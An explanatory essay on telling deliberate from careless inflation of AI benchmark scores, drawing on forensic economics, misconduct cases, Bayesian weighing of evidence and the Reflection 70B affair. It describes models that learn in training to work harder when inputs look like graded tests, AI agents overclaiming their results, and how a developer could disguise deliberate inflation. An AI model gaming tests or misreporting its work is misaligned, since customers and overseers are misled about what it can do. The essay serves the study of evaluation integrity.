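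Investigators can address the objection by asking for the errors that the team caught before publication. In the example above, the bug tracker would list nine errors that had lowered the score and two that had raised it. Adding the nine published errors brings the totals back to ten of each kind. If someone had also planted eight score-raising errors, the totals would be 18 that raised the score and 10 that lowered it.

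Even with complete records, this is a weak test, because 28 honest errors would split at least that unevenly about 9% of the time. Engineers also fix many bugs without recording them. The records may still be valuable as evidence about particular errors. If they show that someone warned that a grader was too generous and nobody fixed it, that is better evidence of recklessness than any count of errors.

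### Whether the inflation follows the reward

Forensic economists use data to look for hidden misconduct. *Forensic Economics* (Zitzewitz, 2012) surveys the field, including studies of teachers who cheat on exams, road builders who skimp on materials and surgeons who perform unnecessary heart operations. Dartmouth College's *Eric Zitzewitz* (2013) describes some of the methods. Researchers compare two sources that should agree, rule out innocent reasons for any difference, and check whether the difference grows when the incentive for misconduct is stronger.

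In *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016) tested whether errors in ski resorts' own reports of fresh snow favour the resorts and follow their incentives. Between 2004 and 2008, resorts in the United States and Canada reported an average of 1.40 inches a day, while a US government model estimated 1.22 inches. This gap alone is weak evidence of exaggeration, because owners build resorts where the most snow falls.

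The researchers then compared weekends with weekdays. More people ski at weekends, and more of them can choose a resort based on that morning's report. Resorts reported 0.24 inches more fresh snow at weekends, a difference of about 22%. The government model showed a weekend difference of only 0.07 inches, which was not statistically significant. A resort's location cannot explain the weekend increase in reported snow, because the location is the same every day.

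The weekend effect was larger at resorts with slopes for experts, who care most about fresh snow, and at resorts that offered no money-back guarantee, though the evidence for both differences was borderline. The effect disappeared after January 2009, when a popular phone app made it easier for skiers to post their own reports from the slopes. Zinman and Zitzewitz call this result only suggestive, since other things, such as webcams, were also changing.

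Two features of the study limit what a similar one could show about AI companies. Resorts clearly exaggerated on average, but the most common weekend effect for a single resort was close to zero, and perhaps 10% to 15% of resorts exaggerated by half an inch or more. The study also could not identify who was responsible. At many resorts one employee measures the snow and the marketing department publishes the figure, so the employee might round up on Saturdays, or the marketers might pick the reading from the summit. OpenAI divides measuring and publishing in a similar way.

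In a study of AI scores, independent re-runs would serve as the baseline, as the government's snow model did. The investigator would subtract the independent score from the developer's published score and check whether the gap varies with the developer's reward for a high score.

| Comparison | Pattern that follows the incentives | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Headline benchmarks and minor ones | Larger gaps on the benchmarks that customers notice | The developer tuned its settings more carefully for the tests it cares about |
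| The developer's model and the rivals in its table | Its own score too high, the rivals' too low | The team knows its own model best |
| Before and after a rule change or the start of outside testing | Gaps shrink from that date, on the affected benchmarks only | A new harness or model generation arrived at the same time |

The choice of headline benchmarks can bias the first comparison. Companies tend to feature the tests on which their model did well, and some of those good results are luck. The gaps between reported and reproduced scores will therefore be larger on those tests even if nobody altered anything. To avoid this bias, the investigator should define headline benchmarks as those the company featured in its previous release, or those its rivals feature.

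Few reports contain the data needed for the comparison with rivals. According to *The novelty exposed*, only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models re-ran the rival models under one evaluation setup, and 22 copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a report on a new family of language models, gives the re-run scores beside the published ones. On four benchmarks, the team's re-runs of rival models came out lower in eight cases, higher in three and the same in one. If lower and higher scores were equally likely, at least eight of the 11 scores that differed would be lower about 11% of the time. The team attributes the differences, the largest of which was 13.4 points, to using one fixed setting for every model instead of each rival's own. Outsiders' re-runs tend to come out lower anyway, so it would be more useful to compare the rivals' shortfall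 with that of the team's own model when someone else runs it.

### How many releases the test would need

The best public data for a first attempt are SPAR's 194 pairs of developers' and outsiders' scores. The gaps between paired scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If 97 of the pairs came from headline benchmarks and 97 from minor ones, a test could reliably detect only a difference of about 4.4 points or more between the two groups' average gaps, which is nearly as large as the overall average gap of 5.0 points. The true difference is probably smaller, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

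A new study could do better by comparing headline and minor benchmarks within the same release. With h headline and m minor benchmarks per release, the number of releases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points is about

(2.8 × 11 × √(1/h + 1/m) / d)².

To test the effect of a rule change, a study would use two benchmarks from each release, one that the rule covers and one that it doesn't. That doubles the number of comparisons, and the study would also need releases from both before and after the change.

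| Design | Difference to detect | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One headline and one minor benchmark per release | 3 points | 211 |
| Four of each | 3 points | 53 |
| Four of each | 5 points | 19 |
| Rule change | 5 points | 152 before and 152 after |
| Rule change, with gaps that vary by only 4 points | 5 points | 21 before and 21 after |

Baack and colleagues counted 139 model releases in 2025, which is enough for some of these designs, but the limiting factor is the supply of independent scores. Testing 53 releases on eight benchmarks each would need 424 scores, more than twice SPAR's total, and outsiders seldom run the minor benchmarks. The last row of the table suggests that money is better spent on matching the developers' settings than on adding releases. The figures also assume that gaps are independent. A company's harness affects all its releases, so the numbers actually needed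 would be higher.

The test would seldom work on a single company. With five releases and four benchmarks of each kind, an investigator could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Like the snow study, the test is better suited to measuring practices across an industry.

Finding that errors favour the developer and follow its incentives would not prove that anyone knew the scores were wrong, because uneven checking can produce the same pattern. Suppose a team makes score-raising and score-lowering errors equally often. On its headline benchmarks, it catches 90% of the errors that lower its score and 20% of those that raise it. It hardly checks its minor benchmarks, where it catches 20% of both kinds. The surviving errors will favour the team eight to one on the headline benchmarks and split evenly on the minor ones. This bias would follow the team's incentives even if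 everyone involved were sincere.

Changes in a developer's errors after outside testing begins can help separate carelessness from deliberate inflation. A team that discovers its checks were uneven and improves them should become more accurate everywhere, including on benchmarks that no outsider runs. If its gaps shrink only on the benchmarks that outsiders run, someone probably knew which scores needed correcting. Timing was also informative in Chicago, where cheating rose in weak classes after schools faced penalties for low scores.

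### Behaviour that appears only during a test

Misconduct follows incentives most clearly when a product performs well only during tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software switched on the full emissions controls during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception and pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

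Recognising a test is not in itself suspicious. A car on a test bench may need to detect that only two of its wheels are turning, so that its stability control doesn't intervene. Volkswagen's software gave the company away by using this information to reduce the emissions controls whenever the test ended. That did nothing to make the test work, and an engineer had to write the instruction.

A system that learns its behaviour can end up doing something similar without anyone instructing it to. Suppose an engineer has a computer tune an engine, with a penalty for emissions measured on the official test cycle and a reward for fuel economy in all driving. Because cleaning the exhaust uses fuel, the best settings will clean it at the speeds and loads that occur in the test and neglect it at others. The engineer may have measured emissions only on the test cycle because that was where the equipment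 was.

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to work more carefully on tasks that look automatically graded. Many of the rewards come from automatic graders, and the tasks they grade often have similar instructions, folder names and answer formats. A model that is careful when it sees these cues, and saves effort when it doesn't, will earn as much reward as one that is careful everywhere. Benchmark items look like the graded tasks and customers' requests often don't, so the published score can be higher than customers would get, even if the developer never trained on the benchmark or told the model to recognise it.

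An investigator can test whether a model responds to the look of a test by running the same problems with and without the usual cues, which are the standard instructions, file names and answer format. As with reworded questions, 16 runs of each version of GPQA Diamond would let the investigator reliably detect a drop of about 2.3 points, with other models as controls. A drop when the cues are changed suggests that the model responds to them, whereas a drop on fresh questions with the cues left in place suggests contamination.

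If the model fails the comparison, the investigator should find out whether the developer ran a similar one and what it did with the result. The investigator should also send half of the runs through an ordinary customer account, to check whether the company has programmed its service to recognise an evaluator's account and give those requests more computing time. A difference between the accounts is harder to produce by accident than a habit the model has learned, but companies sometimes give evaluators higher usage limits as a courtesy, so the investigator should compare the limits on both accounts before drawing a conclusion.

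## Weighing the evidence for intent

Lopsided errors, a drop on fresh questions and a model that works harder when it recognises a test can all occur without anyone meaning to mislead. Each is evidence of intent only as far as it is more probable under deceit than under carelessness. Hospitals face a similar problem when an unusual number of patients die on one nurse's shifts. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, explain how to weigh such evidence with Bayes' rule:

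odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

### A worked example

Suppose that 200 model releases include 25 with inflated scores, 20 because of carelessness and 5 because of deceit. Re-running the benchmarks has identified the 25 but not the reasons, so the odds that any one of them was inflated deliberately are 5 to 20, or 1 to 4.

The investigator checks whether each developer's errors mostly favour that developer. Suppose 5 developers inflated their scores deliberately and 20 did so carelessly. If most errors favour the developer in 80% of the deliberate cases and 40% of the careless ones, four deliberate cases and eight careless ones will show this pattern. A developer who shows it is therefore still twice as likely to have been careless as deceitful.

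The investigator then looks for concealment, such as a disguised file name or a log that someone deleted after questions began. If concealment occurs in 50% of deliberate cases and 5% of careless ones, regardless of the direction of the errors, then 2 deliberate cases and 0.4 careless ones remain. The probability that the inflation was deliberate is therefore 2/2.4, or about 83%.

Finding no concealment would also give a likelihood ratio, 0.50/0.95 or 0.53, which would lower the probability of deceit from 33% to 21%. Green and colleagues stress that in hospital cases, failing to find supporting evidence that a search should have found may be strong evidence of innocence.

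The 83% depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Deliberate cases left | Careless cases left | Probability of deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.0 | 0.4 | 83% |
| Signs of concealment in 20% of careless teams with lopsided errors | 2.0 | 1.6 | 56% |
| Signs of concealment in 50% of careless teams with lopsided errors | 2.0 | 4.0 | 33% |
| One deliberate release instead of five | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
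| One deliberate release, and signs of concealment in 20% of careless teams with lopsided errors | 0.4 | 1.6 | 20% |

The second and third rows show the effect of correlated signals. A disorganised company may check its results unevenly and also lose its logs, and a lost log looks much like a deleted one to an outsider. The investigator therefore needs the rate of apparent concealment among careless teams that already have lopsided errors, which may be much higher than the rate among careless teams in general. If half of them seem to be hiding something, the search for concealment adds no evidence of intent.

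The starting probability of deceit matters as much. About 5% of the accounting corrections that Scholz studied involved fraud, and Karpoff and colleagues found that about 10% led to fraud charges. If the 5% share applied to the 25 inflated releases, the probability of deceit after both signals would be 51%; if the 10% share applied, it would be 69%.

Nobody has measured any of these rates for AI scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, concludes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. An investigator can still use the arithmetic to see which assumptions a conclusion depends on. With starting odds of 1 to 4 for deceit, the combined likelihood ratio has to exceed 4 to make deceit more likely than not, and reach 76 to make it 95% probable.

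Purely statistical signals are rarely strong evidence of intent. In *The Smeesters affair*, the statistician Richard Gill simulated researchers who threw away about a third of their data to move an average, and applied Simonsohn's test for averages that are too similar. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest researchers, the test caught about 12% of the dishonest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

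### Multiplying the wrong numbers

Investigators can multiply the likelihood ratios of independent signals, but not their p-values. In 2003 a Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders. A criminologist had testified that the probability of so many deaths on her shifts was 1 in 342 million, the product of one p-value from each of the three hospitals where she had worked. Green and colleagues report that the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

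The product of the p-values is misleading because an innocent person's p-values average 0.5. Ten p-values of 0.5 multiply to 1 in 1,024, but Fisher's method, which allows for the number of tests, combines them into a p-value of 0.84.

Likelihood ratios can also mislead if the method cannot produce one below 1. *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies* (Klaassen, 2014) proposes a method for university integrity committees. The committee sets the prior odds of fabrication, and a statistician supplies the likelihood ratio, which Klaassen calls the evidential value. The method is for studies with three groups whose averages should lie on a straight line, and it looks for averages that fit the line too well. It compares the hypothesis that the data are honest with whichever version of the fabrication hypothesis best fits the published averages. That version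 always fits at least as well as honesty does, so the evidential value is never below 1 and can never favor honesty.

Klaassen also multiplies the values of separate studies. Klaassen calculates that an honest study gets a value of 2 or more about a quarter of the time. The values of twelve honest studies that meet the method's assumptions would typically multiply to several hundred, which a committee could easily mistake for strong evidence of fabrication.

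The University of Amsterdam used a version of this method to examine articles by the psychologist Jens Förster, who has denied manipulating data. *Evidence can only strengthen a prior belief in low data veracity* (Liberman and Denzler, 2015), a reply by two of Förster's co-authors, states its objection in the title and points out that the university's report relied solely on statistics.

Critics of Klaassen's method are right about its flaws, but correcting for them does not remove the anomaly. Klaassen's values for the 12 studies in one paper by Förster and Denzler multiply to at least 87 million, far more than honest studies would typically give. Matuschek (2015), in *Fraud detection with statistics*, criticised the method and derived a different test, but its results agreed closely with those of the anonymous whistleblower who made the original complaint. Before using any such statistic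 on a benchmark developer, an investigator should calculate it for many developers with no sign of inflation to see how high it usually goes.

### Evidence of intent and of honest error

The US Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) lists evidence that committees can use when these rates are unknown. A committee may infer intention and knowledge from motive, from falsifications that all support one hypothesis, or from falsifications that could not have been accidental, given their number and pattern or the kind of falsification involved. The guidance also lists manipulated images, because altering an image takes a positive act. The equivalent for a benchmark would be a results file that someone edited by hand.

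To judge whether an error was honest, the Office of Research Integrity recommends asking whether it was a single event or part of a pattern, whether it is scientifically plausible, whether other researchers could easily have made it, and whether the person took reasonable steps to correct it. The table applies both lists to benchmark scores.

| Evidence | Benchmark equivalent | Can a statistician get it from published numbers? |
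|---|---|---|
| Falsifications that all support the hypothesis | Errors that all raise the developer's score or lower a rival's | Partly. Re-runs show the direction, but only the bug tracker shows which errors the team caught before publishing |
| A pattern, not a single event | Inflation in several releases | Yes, with independent re-runs |
| Falsification that could not be accidental | Stored answers under a disguised name | Rarely. It takes the software, transcripts or logs |
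| Motive | A score that passed a rival's after a manager asked for it | Partly. The rival's score and the dates are public, but the request is not |
| Drafts, file metadata, email and interviews | A draft announcement with a lower score, or a warning about the grader | No, apart from archived copies of web pages |
| An error others could easily have made | The same outdated test environment at other companies | No, but other developers' public corrections may show it |
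| Steps to correct the record | A corrected score, with rivals re-run under the same settings | Partly. The date of the correction is public, but the date when the team learned of the error is not |

A general motive to inflate scores is almost no evidence of intent, because every company gains from a higher score. Careless and deceitful developers share that motive, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The Office of Research Integrity gives an example of a more specific motive, in which a researcher acts in response to a referee's comments. The comments tie the motive to a particular change at a particular time. An investigator of a benchmark score should likewise look for what happened just before the score changed.

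The honest-error guidance also mentions a person who readily admits a mistake but does not try to explain how it happened. It does not say whether this counts for or against honest error. For a benchmark, an explanation is useful mainly because outsiders can test it, which they cannot do with an apology alone. They could test the Soofi S team's account of a mislabelled dataset, for example.

The most persuasive evidence in the Harold Shipman case came from documents. Other doctors noticed that an unusual number of the English GP's patients were dying, but a 1998 police investigation found too little evidence to charge him. Investigators later learned of altered wills that left patients' assets to Shipman. They also found that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and then changed their medical records to make them appear ill. The false records were stronger evidence of intent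 than the high death rate, which bad luck might have explained. An investigator who suspects that a benchmark score was inflated should use the statistics to decide which logs, drafts and messages to ask for.

### The standard of proof and missing records

Under the US research misconduct rule, the institution must show that the charge is more likely true than not. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Question and Answers*, a scientist who claims honest error must prove that claim to the same standard. The committee must still weigh any credible evidence of honest error when it decides whether the institution has proved misconduct.

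In the worked example, lopsided errors alone give a 33% probability of deceit, which would not meet this standard. Adding concealment raises the probability to 83%, which would. But a committee that found against every developer at 83% would be wrong in about one in six cases.

The right threshold for accusing someone of deceit depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a false accusation is ten times as harmful as letting a deceiver go, an investigator should accuse only when the odds of deceit exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. An accusation of fraud can destroy a small company or a researcher's career, and a retraction seldom repairs all the damage. A university committee hears the accused before it publishes anything, but a critic who posts an accusation online may not.

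Missing records are a harder problem, and the US rule on them has changed. The 2005 version counted missing records as evidence of misconduct if the scientist could have kept them but did not, and if this was a significant departure from accepted practice. Under the current, narrower version, destroying records counts only if the institution proves that the scientist did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Failing to provide records counts if the scientist claims to have them but refuses to hand them over.

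Deleting logs after a written request for them is much stronger evidence of deceit than being unable to produce them. Suppose that 60% of deceitful developers and 40% of careless ones cannot produce their logs. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, because careless people also lose things. Careless developers are much less likely to delete logs after a request. If 1% of them do so, compared with 30% of deceitful developers, the ratio is 30.

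In Gill's account of the Smeesters case, Smeesters's computer crashed after Simonsohn had questioned the data, and the original material from all of his experiments was lost. Smeesters has denied fabricating data. Under the current US rule, the loss would have counted as evidence only if the university could prove that Smeesters had deliberately destroyed the material after learning of the allegations.

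An AI company may routinely delete logs after, say, 30 days. An investigator should therefore ask the company in writing, as early as possible, to keep its evaluation logs, messages and drafts. Deletions after that request are harder to explain as routine than earlier ones.

### Knowledge spread across a company

The guidance is about individuals, but a benchmark score usually passes through many hands. Suppose an engineer knows the team ran a benchmark 12 times. An analyst picks the highest score from a spreadsheet without knowing that the rows are repeated runs of one model. A marketing employee then writes that the model "scores 74%". No single person had the information needed to see that the claim was misleading, although the company as a whole did.

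US research cases offer one way to assign responsibility. *Defining “recklessness” in research misconduct proceedings* describes the case of Frank Sauer, whom the Office of Research Integrity accused of falsifying images in seven grant applications and three papers. Sauer blamed saboteurs and argued that a scientist who had not created the data could not be guilty. In 2017 an administrative law judge ruled that Sauer had adopted the data's flaws by reporting the data. The judge found him reckless because the flaws were repeated and any careful review would have revealed them.

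At a company, this would make whoever publishes a score responsible for its faults. But the current definition of recklessness requires indifference to a known risk, so the marketing employee would probably not meet it. The same article suggests a lesser charge for supervisors, grossly negligent failure to supervise or verify, because committees are reluctant to call a supervisor reckless for failing to act. It warns that a loose definition could bring a flood of complaints about poor supervision.

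Investigators should ask what each person knew on the day of publication, and whether anyone deliberately avoided finding out. If a manager hears that the early runs scored lower and then tells the evaluation team to send only the final number, that instruction is evidence of intent, even if the manager never saw the other runs.

A company that lets an AI agent write up its results may publish a false claim that no person intended. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real scientific requests, judges found overclaiming in 31.4% of their assessments of the agents' work.

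### How an investigation can go wrong

Green and colleagues describe a hospital ward in England where newborn deaths rose and suspicion fell on individual misconduct. A statistician worked out when the rise began, and a specialist recognised the date as the day the hospital changed its supplier of milk formula. An investigator of benchmark scores can also overlook an outside cause by considering only deceit and carelessness. If several developers' scores rise in the same month, the investigator should check whether the benchmark's maintainers changed the grader.

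Expectations can also distort the evidence itself. In a hypothetical example from Green and colleagues, deaths on a ward double for reasons that have nothing to do with a newly hired nurse. A fair reviewer would call 10 deaths suspicious in the year before the nurse arrived and 20 in the year after. A reviewer who knows the nurse is under suspicion, and is only slightly biased by it, counts 5 and 30, so the risk appears to rise sixfold instead of doubling.

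The reviewer who sorts a developer's errors into innocent and suspicious ones should not know whose errors they are. The investigator can remove the names and mix in errors from other developers. The reviewer should also not see incriminating emails before sorting. Otherwise the emails influence the number of errors judged suspicious, and a committee that weighs both that number and the emails counts the emails twice.

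Screening many developers will eventually make an innocent one look guilty. If a test raises a false alarm 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm across the 139 model releases in Baack and colleagues' survey would be 75%, even if every score were accurate. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% would mean flagging only releases with p-values below about 1 in 2,800. That threshold would protect innocent developers, but the test would miss most guilty ones.

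The weight of an odd pattern in a developer's scores also depends on how the investigation began. The pattern is new evidence if an employee's tip prompted the investigation, but if the pattern itself prompted it, the investigator has already used it and needs other evidence. Gill complained that the university's report did not explain how Simonsohn had come to examine Smeesters's work. Simonsohn later said that someone had drawn attention to one of the papers.

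Gill also objected that the committee's correction for multiple tests included an estimate of how many of the tested suspicions were true, which he called a "presumption of guilt". The same criticism applies to any starting odds, including the 1 to 4 in the worked example. An expert can avoid it by reporting the likelihood ratio and leaving the starting odds to whoever decides the case, as Klaassen recommends. The decision-maker still has to choose them, but others can then see and dispute the choice.

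A developer that knows investigators look for lopsided errors can imitate ordinary carelessness by leaving in a few errors that lower its own score on benchmarks that get little attention. Suppose that such tactics reduce the share of deliberate cases with lopsided errors from 80% to 50%, and the share with visible concealment from 50% to 10%. Among the 25 inflated releases, an average of 0.25 deliberate cases and 0.4 careless ones would then show both signs, and the probability of deceit in a release showing both would fall from 83% to 38%. A published list of suspicious signs therefore loses value as developers adapt to it, but random checks of saved answers remain useful because the developer cannot know in advance which items the investigator will draw.

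### Penalising inflation whatever its cause

Given these difficulties, a leaderboard or regulator might do better to ignore intent. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) takes this approach to models that behave differently in tests. It borrows the term "defeat device" from the emissions law that US regulators applied to Volkswagen, and defines it by behaviour alone. A model has a defeat device if some feature of its input distinguishes tests from ordinary use, the model responds differently to that feature without anyone declaring it, and the difference improves the test result. The definition applies whether an engineer built the behaviour or it emerged in training.

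Ferrara describes emissions law as imposing strict liability for engineered devices, meaning that a manufacturer is responsible whatever its state of mind. Ferrara suggests this as a model for AI, together with compulsory comparisons of behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, but considers it an open legal question whether strict liability could extend to devices that no one installed.

The case for treating all inflation alike is strong. A customer who chooses a model because of an inflated score loses as much from carelessness as from deceit. Regulators would only need to re-run the benchmark, not search company email, and nobody would have to accuse anyone of lying. Companies would also have a reason to check their good results as carefully as their bad ones, which would reduce the uneven checking that makes honest errors look deliberate.

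One objection to equal penalties is that they deter deceivers less, because deceivers hide what they did. Suppose an inflated score is worth $1 million to a company and the fine is $4 million. If investigators catch careless inflation half the time, the expected fine is $2 million, so checking the score is worthwhile. If they catch concealed inflation a tenth of the time, the expected fine is $400,000, so cheating is profitable. A fine above $10 million would deter the deceiver but would be very harsh on the careless company.

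Strict penalties could also discourage honesty. Outsiders found the Soofi S leak because the developers had published their training data, and a team that expected a large fine might have kept the data private. Penalties would need to allow for chance too, because an honest single run on GPQA Diamond scores more than 2.3 points above the model's average about one time in six.

Intent also matters because it helps predict what a company will do next. A careless team that fixes its grader will probably publish accurate scores afterwards, but a team that knowingly published a false score may do so again. Customers also have reason to doubt that team's other claims, including those about safety.

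A workable compromise is to separate the decision about the score from the decision about the people. Klaassen argues that doubt should favour the accused in criminal law but should favour science in science, so a journal should withdraw a paper when fabrication is at least as likely as not. A leaderboard could be stricter and remove any score it cannot reproduce, without giving any other reason. It could penalise companies less for errors they report themselves and more for concealment, which investigators can observe. An accusation of deceit would need evidence about what particular people knew. Terminal-Bench's rules, which define cheating without mentioning intent, already come close to this approach.

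### Records worth requiring

It is usually impossible to tell whether a score was deliberately inflated, because nobody kept the evidence or only the accused has it. Leaderboards, customers and regulators could accept a score only if the developer keeps certain records.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Every full run and leaderboard submission, with dates and model versions | How many tries lay behind the published score |
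| Settings, item list and number of runs, registered before the first run | Whether someone chose them after seeing the results |
| The model's answer and grade for every item | Whether the grader was at fault, and which model produced the answers |
| Transcripts of every agent run | Whether the agent used a loophole or stored answers |
| Code history and a dated list of known faults | Who had heard of a problem before publication |
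| A named person's signed statement for each published score | Whether the person responsible had seen the other records |

If the person who signs the statement must first read the number of runs and the list of known faults, the company can no longer say that the engineer and the marketing department knew different things. A false statement would then be good evidence of intent, or at least of recklessness.

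Written agreements can also help show intent. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, the two organisations kept the partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, and they agreed only verbally that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This is not evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, but an investigator would have only people's recollections to show what the parties had agreed and whether particular employees knew of it.

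A developer's own records are weaker evidence than records someone else keeps. If a benchmark's questions and answers are public, the developer can run the benchmark 50 times in private, then register its settings and log one official run. The maintainers can prevent this by keeping the answers on their own server, as ImageNet's organisers did, which let them count Baidu's submissions. For public benchmarks, bills for computing time can reveal unlogged runs.

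Explicit rules make later violations stronger evidence of intent. In the earlier example, 60% of deceitful teams and 20% of careless ones used undisclosed best-of-N selection, a likelihood ratio of only 3. Suppose the benchmark's maintainers ban the practice and make every submitter sign a statement that they have read the ban. If the rates fall to 40% and 2%, the ratio rises to 20. This only works if the rule is precise. Had ImageNet's submission limit included the words "per team", it would have ruled out the Baidu team leader's defence.

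According to *Defining “recklessness” in research misconduct proceedings*, the US Food and Drug Administration can disqualify a clinical researcher who submits false information either deliberately or repeatedly, so it does not need to prove intent when the conduct recurs. A benchmark could likewise treat a developer's first breach of a written rule as an error to correct, and a second breach of that rule as though it were deliberate.

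## Reflection 70B and Llama 4 taken through the steps

When outsiders began to doubt two prominent releases, Reflection 70B (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025), they had none of these records, only the announcements, the released files and whatever they could test in a few days. More evidence came out later in both cases, so we can compare what the checks could have established at the time with what people know now.

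### The claims for Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, co-founder and chief executive of the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model. The company, also known as OthersideAI, had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on synthetic data from the start-up Glaive AI, training it to notice and correct its own mistakes before answering. According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), Shumer claimed that the model beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks. The company had used LLM Decontaminator to check for overlap with the test questions.

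The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, immediately looked suspicious. Shumer reported 99.2%, which means only 10 or 11 of the 1,319 test answers were marked wrong. DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?* (2024) notes that some answers in the key are wrong, so a model that solved every problem correctly would still lose marks. DailyAI concluded that a model could exceed 99% only by giving the same wrong answers as the key.

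A faulty grader could also produce that score by crediting answers that didn't match the key. The model's answers to the items with wrong keys would show which explanation was right, but an outsider who knew just the total could conclude only that something was probably wrong.

The arithmetic check would have misled an investigator. If the reported GPQA score of 55.3% refers to the 198 Diamond questions, no single run could have produced it, because 109 correct answers give 55.1% and 110 give 55.6%. An average of two runs could have. The scores for GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 harder mathematics problems, both pass the check. A month later the developers reproduced the GPQA score almost exactly and withdrew the other two.

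### Failed replications and a private service

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, tested the files that Shumer had put on Hugging Face and found that they did worse than the unmodified Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and the files were a mixture of several models, and that the version on his company's servers did better. He then gave selected testers access to a private service. Artificial Analysis said in a statement, which the forum user Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, that the private service performed impressively, though below the original claims, but that the testers could not verify which model they were using. A later set of files on Hugging Face scored much worse than the private service had.

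By 9 September, an investigator could say that the published scores did not reflect the performance of the model people could download. That was benchmark inflation, whatever the cause, because Shumer had presented the download as the model with those scores.

The upload explanation also had a gap. If the private service was running the good model, the team already had the right files and could have copied them to Hugging Face. Instead, Shumer wrote that the new upload still had a problem and that "we just started training over again". Artificial Analysis asked why the released version was not the one it had tested. A month later, the AI researcher Alexander Moini was still asking why it had taken so long to publish the files.

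The most serious accusation was that the private service was passing users' questions to another company's model. Users found that the service sometimes identified itself as Anthropic's Claude. Air Street Press' *Reflections on reflection*, an investor's newsletter, reported that the service then appeared to switch between Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a Llama model. The newsletter said the affair looked like "genuine fraud" and labelled this its opinion.

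As on Chatbot Arena, a model's statements about its own identity are weak evidence, because it can pick up another model's name from its training text. Comparing wrong answers would have given better evidence. Suppose the service and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both missed the same 20 multiple-choice questions. Two unrelated models might choose the same wrong option half the time, while a service that relayed Claude's answers might match Claude 95% of the time. A match on 19 of the 20 would then be about 20,000 times as likely for a relay as for an unrelated model. The investigator would have to measure the 50% rate on other models, including some trained on Claude's output, since those might share its mistakes. They would also need to send all the questions at the same time, in case the service switched models.

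### The post-mortem

In early October 2024, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a post-mortem along with the model files, training data and evaluation code. VentureBeat (2024) reports that Chaudhary blamed the inflated MATH and GSM8K scores on a bug in the evaluation code, which had mishandled replies from an external service.

VentureBeat gives no further detail of the mechanism, but a fault of this kind could plausibly raise a score. Many harnesses use a second model to judge whether the tested model's answer matches the correct one. If the code treats every reply except "no" as a match, a time-out or error message counts as a pass. Correct answers would have passed anyway, so the fault can only raise the score.

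The table compares the original scores with the corrected ones. The last column is the standard error of the change, based on Wang's estimate of run-to-run noise and assuming one run per score.

| Benchmark | Items | Original | Corrected | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 89.9 | 90.94 | +1.0 | 0.2 |
| GPQA | 198 | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 | 3.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 91 | 89.02 | −2.0 | 2.3 |
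| MATH | 5,000 | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 99.2 | 95.22 | −4.0 | 0.5 |
| IFEval | 541 | 90.13 | 87.63 | −2.5 | 1.4 |

Chaudhary wrote that he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, co-founder of Hyperbolic Labs, which had hosted the model, objected that at least four had changed. Chance could account for the changes on HumanEval and IFEval, so it is fair for Chaudhary to count those two as reproduced. But besides the two scores he said he hadn't reproduced, the MMLU score also changed by more than chance can explain. The new MMLU score is higher, and the published explanation doesn't cover the change.

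Best-of-N selection cannot explain the MATH score. The 8.9-point drop is about 20 times the run-to-run noise on 5,000 items, and even reporting the best of 50 runs would raise the score by only about 2.3 times that noise.

The sizes of the two large drops raise a question about the bug itself. If it passed a share f of the model's wrong answers, then

f = (original score − true score) / (100 − true score).

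For MATH, f is 8.9/29.2, or 30%. For GSM8K it is 3.98/4.78, or 83%. A fault that occurred at random and equally often on both benchmarks would have given a GSM8K score of about 96.7%, not the 99.2% that Shumer announced. One bug could still have caused both results if, for example, the external service failed more often during the GSM8K run. The service's replies, if anyone saved them, would show whether it did.

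The team could have found the fault before the launch. On these figures, about 11% of the passes on MATH were false, so reading 26 passes at random would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one false pass.

### What the bug leaves open

A bug in the developers' grading code helps explain why the private service fell short of the original claims, since the corrected mathematics scores are also lower. It cannot explain why the later files did worse than the private service, or why outsiders, using their own code, found the first public files worse than the model they came from. Shumer's account of the faulty upload explains the poor results from the first files.

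Chaudhary said that he could reproduce some of the odd behaviour, but that the service had never used Claude or filtered out words. He also said that the service ran on Glaive's computers and that Shumer had no access to its code or servers. If so, Shumer was vouching for a system he couldn't inspect.

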